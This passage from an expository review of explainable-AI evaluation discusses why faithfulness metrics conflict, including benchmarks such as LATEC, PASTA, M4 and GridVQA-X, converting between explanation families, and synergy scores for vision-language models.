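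The rankings also varied between photographs. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking for every photograph and 0 means random rankings, no metric exceeded 0.48, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. This result alone does not prove a metric wrong, since the best method may differ from one photograph to another. Tomsett and colleagues stress that they tested only one model, so their experiment shows that metrics can be inconsistent but does not measure how often they are.

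### One requirement, left incomplete

Shanklin and colleagues take a third view, that all the metrics test whether an explanation is accurate, but explanations don't have a specified meaning. A rationale could mean that the prediction depends on the selected words or that those words are enough to produce it. An attribution could be a forecast of how the output will change, a ranking of features, or a way to select a few of them. In 2021, Jacovi and Goldberg had already called the faithfulness requirement "vague and incomplete" and proposed completing it with the causal story that people read into an explanation.

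The three-word review is evidence against treating every conflict as measurement error, because all its numbers are exact and better measurement could not make the two metrics agree. The example doesn't favor either of the other two views, which differ mainly in their practical advice. If faithfulness covers several quantities, a benchmark should name and report each one. If it is one incomplete requirement, the purpose of the explanation should determine which metric to use. Azzolin and colleagues similarly recommended that researchers working on graph networks choose a metric's settings to suit the task.

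The argument for the incomplete requirement is partly circular. Shanklin and colleagues include only metrics that score an explanation using the model's outputs, then cite this shared standard as evidence of a common concept. Their framework leaves out the different concept held by someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the network's internal computation. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the three sources of disagreement can occur together, and that some choices, such as the reference, could count as part of either how faithfulness is measured or what it means.

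### Damaging an explanation on purpose

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested metrics without assuming a perfect score. They took explanations of models for 13 real tabular datasets and converted each explanation into one curve per feature, showing how each value of the feature affects the prediction. They then made the curves worse by known amounts, either by adding noise or by shuffling the effects along the curve so that, for example, a low income might get the effect of a high one. Finally, they checked whether each metric gave the undamaged version a better score.

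The table shows how often each metric gave the better score to the undamaged explanation. Chance is 0.5, and the noise is relative to how much each curve varies.

| Metric | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Selbæk and Hammer's metric | 0.932 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
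| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

Selbæk and Hammer's own metric adds up the curves and measures how well the sum reproduces the model's predictions on new data. It does about as well as faithfulness correlation, with no statistically significant difference between them.

The damaged version usually scores better on sparseness and complexity. Both metrics measure how concentrated an attribution is, and noise tends to inflate the importance of a few features. They weren't meant to measure faithfulness, but a benchmark that averages them with faithfulness scores could give the damaged version a better score. Max-sensitivity measures stability. It probably detects the damage well because noise and shuffling make the curves jagged, so a smooth but false curve could also score well.

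Selbæk and Hammer think infidelity fails on shuffled curves because it mainly measures the size of the attributions, which shuffling preserves. It may also fail partly because the curves contain contributions, while infidelity with Gaussian noise treats attributions as rates of change.

In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tested 17 metrics on models that process documents. They also judged infidelity unreliable, along with monotonicity, but found moderate to strong agreement among several of the other faithfulness metrics. The same two metrics gave odd results in XAI-Bench, so much of the disagreement among faithfulness metrics may come from a few of them.

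### LATEC: 20 metrics on images and 3D data

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark LATEC, presented in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, to measure the conflict on a larger scale. It covers 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics, of which 11 measure faithfulness, six stability and three complexity. It uses three datasets for each of three data types: images, 3D volumes such as medical scans, and point clouds, which represent an object as points in space. With three networks per dataset, LATEC tests 7,560 combinations and produces 378,000 scores.

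Klein and colleagues tested whether a method's ranks under different metrics varied less than random ranks would. At their significance level, random ranks would pass about 10% of the time. On images, four methods passed in only about 27% of cases, including Gradient x Input and occlusion, which covers parts of the input and records the change in output. Kernel SHAP passed in a large majority of cases, but mainly because most metrics ranked it near the bottom. How much the metrics disagreed depended much more on the explanation method than on the dataset or network.

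Occlusion ranks anywhere from 2nd to 16th for faithfulness on images, depending on the metric. It ranks 3rd on region perturbation and 16th on pixel flipping, although both metrics remove the highest-scoring parts first. Region perturbation replaces square patches with random values, while pixel flipping turns groups of pixels black. Both metrics set the same requirement, so the gap looks more like a measurement problem than a difference in what they mean by faithfulness.

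Klein and colleagues object to the common practice of averaging scores from a few metrics, because the metrics use different scales and one extreme score can dominate. Instead, they take the median score for each dataset and network, average these medians, and rank the methods separately on each metric. They then report the mean, median and spread of the ranks. The spread matters because some faithfulness metrics rank occlusion near the top and others near the bottom, while its mean rank of 9.3 alone would suggest a mediocre method.

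They mainly recommend Expected Gradients, which averages gradients over many baselines instead of one. They say it is consistently among the best methods for faithfulness and stability, but on point clouds its mean faithfulness rank is 8.0 out of 14, slightly worse than the middle. On images, it ranks last on all three complexity metrics.

### What a leaderboard can average

Averaging metrics is most meaningful when they measure the same property and have independent errors. Repeating one test with different random seeds satisfies both conditions. Using several replacement values for removed features may also help, unless the purpose requires a particular one. Averaging does not cancel errors that the metrics share, so if five metrics all rely on inputs unfamiliar to the model, their average can still be wrong.

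LATEC also shows that counting metrics can mislead. On the volume data, three of the 11 faithfulness metrics give all 17 methods the same ranks, in an order that largely follows the paper's list of methods. Tied or missing scores may be the cause, but either way the mean rank includes the same ordering three times.

When metrics measure different properties, their average depends on the weight given to each. In the three-word review, weighting sufficiency and comprehensiveness equally favours "superb". "Never" scores higher only if comprehensiveness gets more than two-thirds of the weight. Equal weighting is also a choice, and the model's outputs can't justify it. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu et al., 2026) combines eight metrics into an overall score for attributions of a model's uncertainty, while concluding that no single metric is enough. This score is useful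 only to someone who accepts its balance between properties such as correctness and compactness.

Mean ranks also depend on which other methods are included. Suppose X beats Y on one metric and Y beats X on another, so both have a mean rank of 1.5. If a method Z is added that ranks between them on the first metric and last on the second, X still averages 1.5, but Y averages 2.

A leaderboard also needs a baseline that contains no information about the model. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that LATEC compares methods with one another and does not establish whether any of them is faithful, so even the top-ranked method could be poor. Random attributions or shuffled curves provide a minimum standard. Such baselines can also reveal a faulty metric, as in the experiment by Tomsett and colleagues, where the edge detector came first without using the classifier.

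If the metrics still conflict after these checks, Sarpong and Commey advise reporting several different ones along with their disagreements. That is reasonable for a general comparison of methods, but a user who has to pick one explanation must also decide what it is for. A user who wants a short passage that is enough to produce the model's verdict on a review should use sufficiency, which favors "superb". A user who wants the word whose removal would most weaken that verdict should use comprehensiveness, which favors "never".

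## Why one benchmark does not cover all data types and explanation families

Even if everyone agreed on comprehensiveness as the metric, it could not show whether the best graph explanation in BAGEL is better than the best counterfactual in CEL. A score that covered both would need four things:

- a way to convert one kind of explanation into another without losing what it tells the user;
- a removal operation that means the same for every data type;
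- a standard to compare explanations with, available for every data type;
- computation that stays affordable for large inputs.

Each is available for some data types or explanation families, so several benchmarks have crossed one boundary at a time.

### Removing an edge, a word, a pixel and an income

An edge is easy to remove because the result is still a graph, but deletion can have a side effect. Suppose a network scores a bank account by averaging the values of four linked accounts. If those values are 3, 1, 0 and −2, the average is 0.5. Deleting the edge to the account with value 0 raises the average to 0.67, while keeping the edge and setting that account's value to zero changes nothing.

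Deleting a word may make the sentence ungrammatical, and it moves every later word up one place. Replacing the word is no easier, since words have no average that could be substituted. Some language models are trained to handle a marker for a hidden word, but for others the marker is as unusual an input as a broken sentence.

Images have no pixel value that means "missing". Painting a pixel black, for example, removes nothing from a photograph of the night sky if the pixel was already black. Removing a single pixel also usually has little effect, because its neighbours contain nearly the same information. Benchmarks therefore often remove patches, which requires choosing a patch size as well as a replacement value.

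An income can only be replaced with another number, and the choice of number can reverse the effect. The refused applicant's score rises if the replacement is the average income and falls if it is zero.

The amount removed is just as hard to match across data types. The top 10% of features is 77 words in an average film review, about 5,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph, and less than one column in the loan table.

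The benchmark *M4* (2023) covers two data types, images and text. Li, Du and colleagues apply the same faithfulness metrics to models for both, including ResNets and transformers, so researchers can check whether a method that ranks well on images also ranks well on text. Their poster, *A Unified XAI Benchmark for Faithfulness Evaluation of Feature Attribution Methods*, lists 5,000 ImageNet photographs as the image data. The scores themselves are harder to compare, because blacking out image patches and hiding words change a model's output by different amounts regardless of the explanation. Comparing each score with the score for random removal in the same data type would correct for part of this difference.

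*M4* also stays within one explanation family, attributions. So does LATEC, which leaves out text.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares explanations that score single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans, and it matches the amount removed for each, though only within text. Spans contain more tokens, so removing the same number of top items for each kind would remove the most text for spans. The paper therefore counts the distinct tokens in the top spans and removes that many for the other two kinds. If the top pair of spans in the film review is "the acting" and "truly superb", the test also removes the four tokens that the single-token explanation scores highest. This makes the comparison fairer, but the test no longer uses the information about which tokens work together.

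### What conversion loses

Converting an attribution into a rationale discards signs and sizes. The refused applicant's attributions are −0.3 for income, −0.4 for debt and −0.2 for years in the job, so keeping the top two gives "income and debt". An applicant with attributions of 0.3, −0.4 and 0 would get the same rationale, although her income counted in her favour. The cut-off can also change rankings, as in BAGEL, where a different rule for shortening soft masks moved GNNExplainer from above Zorro to below it.

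Converting a counterfactual into an attribution loses more. The counterfactual with a debt of 11 changes only debt, so the obvious conversion gives debt all the importance and income none, although the model uses both. Scoring each feature by the size of the change it would need is worse. The applicant could get her loan by changing her debt by 15% of its range or her income by 18% of its range, so income would look more important because it takes a larger change to have the same effect.

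Taking the inverse of the change corrects the order of the features. To reach the threshold by changing only one feature, the applicant would have to change her debt by 14.6% of its range, or her income or years in the job by 17.5%. The inverses of these numbers are in the ratio 2.4 to 2 to 2, the same as the model's weights multiplied by the features' ranges. The conversion therefore recovers the model's slopes, and the ratio is the same for every refused applicant. But it loses the amount of debt she would have to pay off, which was the point of the explanation.

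An attribution cannot give that amount either. If the lender raised the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5, the applicant would have to pay off more than 15 thousand instead of more than 8.75 thousand, but the attributions would stay the same because they describe the score.

### Rebuilding the model from an explanation

Selbæk and Hammer convert explanations into a predictor. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, the explanation alone should be enough to reproduce the model's outputs.

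Two of the four methods they compare already return curves. Partial dependence shows the model's average output at each value of a feature while the other features vary as they do in the data. Accumulated local effects add up small changes in the output along the feature's range, using only cases near each value. SHAP and LIME return numbers for individual cases, so Selbæk and Hammer sort the cases into 20 groups by the feature's value, average the attributions in each group and join the averages into a curve. LIME's slopes need an extra step first. For case i and feature j, the slope β becomes a contribution:

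$$\phi_{ij} = \beta_{ij}\,(x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j)$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's mean. The predictor adds up the values of all the curves at a new case, plus a constant.

This works perfectly for the loan formula. The refused applicant's curves give −0.3, −0.4 and −0.2, and adding these to the average score of 0.8 gives her actual score of −0.1. On 13 real tables with four types of model, the results vary. They are measured by R², where 1 means that the predictor matches the model on new data and 0 means that it does no better than always giving the model's average output.

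| Source of the curves | R², curves added unchanged | R², curves rescaled to fit |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |
| Model outputs, no explanation | – | 0.781 |

SHAP leads partial dependence by 0.096 when the curves are left unchanged, but by only 0.018 when each curve can be stretched or shrunk. Most of its lead comes from the scale of the curves rather than their shape. The lead also depends on the data. SHAP was slightly worse than partial dependence on each of five synthetic tables with independent features, by 0.005 on average. Selbæk and Hammer prove that partial dependence curves give the best possible sum of single-feature curves when features are independent.

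The last row is a control that uses the same grouping but averages the model's own outputs instead of attributions. Selbæk and Hammer say that every explanation method beats the control, which is true of all of them except LIME. Because the control scores 0.78 without an explanation, little of the scale remains for telling explanations apart.

The conversion can discard all the information in an explanation. When a model multiplies two independent features with mean 0, SHAP gives each feature half the product. But averaging over all cases with the same value of either feature cancels the positive and negative products, so both curves are flat and the R² is 0. Selbæk and Hammer accept that an explanation cannot score higher on their test by describing interactions.

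They also warn against a simpler conversion, which predicts a new case by averaging the SHAP totals of similar cases. Those totals always equal the model's output minus its average output, so the way a total is divided among the features does not affect the prediction. The refused applicant's total is −0.9, and an invented explanation that assigned all of it to her income would get the same score as the correct one.

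Their test puts curves and attributions on one scale. But a rationale has no values to add up, and a single counterfactual gives the model's decision at only one other point, which is too little to rebuild a predictor.

### Standards that exist for only some inputs

Benchmarks that compute exact averages need a known data distribution, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs or English sentences. Benchmarks that use human rationales need inputs in which people can recognise the evidence, which rules out citation networks.

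A benchmark that asks people to rate the finished explanation does not need marked evidence. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) introduces PASTA, a test of this kind for images. PASTA compares heatmaps, which are attributions drawn over the picture, with explanations that list concepts. It covers seven networks, 20 explanation methods and 1,000 images from four datasets. Twenty-four people supplied about 633,000 ratings, an average of more than 26,000 each.

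They answered six questions about the explanations. Two asked whether an explanation matched how they would explain the class themselves and whether they could trust it. Two more asked whether it was easy to understand and whether people of different backgrounds could understand it. The last two asked how much the explanation changed after a slight change to the image and after a strong one. Kazmierczak and colleagues kept the questions separate because an explanation can be clear without making sense, as when a heatmap highlights a dog to explain the prediction "cat".

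People preferred heatmaps on the first five questions, but not on the one about a strong change, where the explanation should change too. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that changes are harder to notice in a heatmap laid over a picture. If so, the same effect would have helped heatmaps on the question about slight changes, where looking stable was an advantage. The comparison may also partly reflect differences between the networks, because the concept explanations come from networks designed to predict concepts first and then the class.

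Kazmierczak and colleagues trained a network to predict the ratings, to avoid asking people every time. Both families of explanation must be in the same format, so an image encoder turns the picture with its heatmap into a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for a sentence that names the concepts. The scoring network receives this list and a class label.

The PASTA score uses no input from the model being explained, so two models with opposite reasons for a prediction would get the same score if their heatmaps looked the same. PASTA therefore compares two explanation families by how much they appeal to people. Because appeal is a different property from faithfulness, Kazmierczak and colleagues propose using their score alongside faithfulness metrics.

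The shortage of standards is also worse for some explanation families than for others. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications that introduced metrics for explanations and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. For each family, the table shows how many groups researchers have already used, and the total when the groups that the reviewers consider adaptable are included. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, that imitates the original one.

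| Explanation family | Already in use | Including adaptable groups |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions, including rationales | 25 | 25 |
| Examples, including counterfactuals | 15 | 25 |
| Surrogates | 11 | 21 |
| Concepts | 6 | 22 |
| Explanations in sentences | 2 | 17 |

Fifteen groups could apply to all five explanation families, and 19 belong to just one. The numbers in the right-hand column are mostly untested judgements. Dembinsky and colleagues call the lack of transfer between families a missed opportunity.

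They consider most metrics independent of the data format, which suggests that metrics are harder to transfer between explanation families than between data types. The formulas are independent of the format, and the one for comprehensiveness, for example, works with any input. But someone still has to decide what it means to remove an edge from a graph or an income value from a table, and the results depend on that decision.

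### When a model uses pictures and words together

Models that answer questions about pictures combine two data types, images and text, in each prediction. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (2025) argues that explaining each input separately misrepresents these models, because their answers depend on how the inputs influence each other.

In *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) found that the usual tests have the same problem. They ran eight explanation methods and a random baseline on three vision-language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using three sets of questions. Each method scored the image patches and the words of the question. One test removed and restored the highest-scoring patches while leaving the words unchanged, and the other removed and restored the highest-scoring words while leaving the image unchanged.

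The two rankings of the methods were almost unrelated, with a Kendall's τ of −0.06. Nine entries form 36 pairs, so this corresponds to 17 pairs in the same order and 19 in opposite orders.

Ky and colleagues attribute the conflict to redundancy between the question and the image. For example, if a model tends to answer yes to questions like "Is there a tennis racket?", removing the racket from the image barely lowers its confidence, so a heatmap that correctly marks the racket gets a poor score. In the extreme case, where either the question or the image alone is enough for the answer, removing patches changes nothing and every heatmap gets the same score.

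The results for separate datasets loosely fit this explanation. The correlation was 0.22 on questions about whether an object is present and 0.50 on a set whose questions were designed to require the picture. With only nine entries, even 0.50 could be chance (p = 0.08). Another possible cause, besides redundancy, is that a method may be better at scoring patches than words.

Their repair removes the top patches $I_k$ and the top words $T_k$ both separately and together. For a picture I, a question T and the model's confidence f, the deletion half of their score is the average over different amounts k of

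$$f(I \setminus I_k,\, T \setminus T_k) - f(I \setminus I_k,\, T) - f(I,\, T \setminus T_k) + f(I, T)$$

The other half starts from a blank picture and a blank question and restores the same parts. The formula measures synergy, the part of the effect that appears only when the two inputs work together. Its treatment of redundancy can be illustrated with a model whose confidence is 0.9 with everything present and 0.5 when it has to guess.

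| Model and explanation | Patches removed | Words removed | Both removed | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both inputs; correct parts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Either input is enough; correct parts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Either input is enough; irrelevant parts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The score works when the model needs both inputs. When either input alone is enough, the case that motivated the repair, the correct explanation scores below a useless one. The restoring half of the score gives the same values. The fall in confidence after removing both parts would rank the correct explanation first in both cases, at 0.4 against 0. Ky and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing datasets that discourage answers from the text alone, but some of their questions still allow such answers.

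In Ky and colleagues' ranking, AttnLRP, which passes relevance back through a transformer's layers, had the highest average score at 0.102, and random attributions scored 0.073. TAM and LLaVA-CAM, two methods designed for vision-language models, scored only 0.081. Ky and colleagues conclude that these two mostly detect visible objects. The two methods may also have lost points for correctly marking objects that the model could have done without.

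The repair does make the score much faster to compute. Exactly measuring the interaction between every patch and every word requires twice as many model runs for each additional patch or word. Even after grouping patches and words to make the calculation possible, an exact score took 281 seconds for one picture and question. The new score took 11 seconds and ranked 200 cases in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. For 1,000 questions, that is about 3 hours per method and model instead of 78. The high correlation is evidence that the new score approximates the exact one well, but because both measure the same kind of synergy, it is not evidence that synergy is a good standard.

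### Grid puzzles with an honest model and a shortcut model

In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) instead built the expected explanation into the training data. Their pictures are grids of coloured shapes, with questions such as "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" They trained two copies of the same network. One learned from puzzles that also had red squares elsewhere in the grid, so it had to use the positions. The other learned from puzzles where all the red squares were left of the circle, so it could just count them.

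The shortcut model answered every question of its own kind correctly but only 49% of the others. It answered only 8% correctly when the questions gave both shape and colour and used two reference objects. It still answered every question without positions correctly, which is good evidence that it had learned the shortcut.

Belsare and colleagues treat the counted squares and the reference circle as the only correct explanation because, they say, changing any other object cannot change the answer. But turning a green triangle on the left of the circle into a red square raises the count by one. A model that counts correctly has to check every object, so an explanation that gives some importance to the other objects isn't necessarily wrong.

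Belsare and colleagues conclude that the methods they tested fail to tell the two models apart, but the evidence is stronger for some methods than for others. MultiViz assigned about 44% of its importance to the correct objects for both models, and its heatmaps overlapped with those objects by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. MultiSHAP, which measures interactions with Shapley values, assigned 61.6% to the correct objects for the honest model and 68.9% for the shortcut model. They count this result against MultiSHAP, but a perfect explanation of the shortcut would score 100% in the puzzles where the shortcut works, because every red square in them is a correct object.

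Another method, EMAP, estimates how much of the predictive power comes from combining the picture with the question. Its estimate for the shortcut model was about 60%. Belsare and colleagues call this result a hallucination, but counting red squares does require both the words "red squares" and the picture. For the honest model, the estimate fell from 0.821 with one reference object to 0.673 with three. They expected it to rise with the number of objects but do not prove that it has to.

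Comparing two models with the same design and known differences is still a useful test, because it can show whether an explanation changes when the model's reasoning does. This comparison doesn't require a common scale for image patches and words.

Saifullah and colleagues compared 13 methods on document models that combine several data types, using eight datasets and three tasks. Occlusion was the most faithful and interpretable overall, perhaps partly because it measures the effect of covering parts of the input, as many faithfulness metrics do.

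### The case for separate benchmarks

It may be right to keep benchmarks separate, because people want explanations for different reasons. A refused loan applicant wants to know how much debt to pay off, and the lender's engineer wants to know whether the model relies on postcodes. A score for both explanations could be based only on what they have in common, which is little more than the names of some features. Dembinsky and colleagues likewise advise users to start from the type of explanation and then choose metrics for the qualities they care about.

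Some families also allow tests that don't apply to others. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asks a vision-language model what it would answer given different inputs, for instance without the picture. The researchers then supply those inputs and check whether the model gives that answer. A heatmap contains no such prediction, so a benchmark that included heatmaps would have to drop this test. The paper limits its claim to behaviour, since a model can predict its own answers correctly without describing the computation behind them.

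This argument is convincing for researchers who are improving one kind of explanation. It is less helpful to a lender deciding whether to send applicants an attribution or a counterfactual, since no benchmark of either family compares the two. The lender could compare them in an experiment by giving each kind of explanation to a different group of refused applicants, asking them to choose a change they could make within a year, and counting how many of the choices would lead to approval. Hong and Roth's experiment had a similar design, in which a language model predicted another model's answers from several kinds of explanation. Such tests measure performance on the same task, so the explanations don't have to be converted to a common form, but a counterfactual that helps applicants more than an attribution does might still help engineers less.

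Separate benchmarks could also share the measurements that do not depend on an explanation's content, such as running time and agreement between repeated runs. These mean the same thing for a heatmap, a list of words and a counterfactual.
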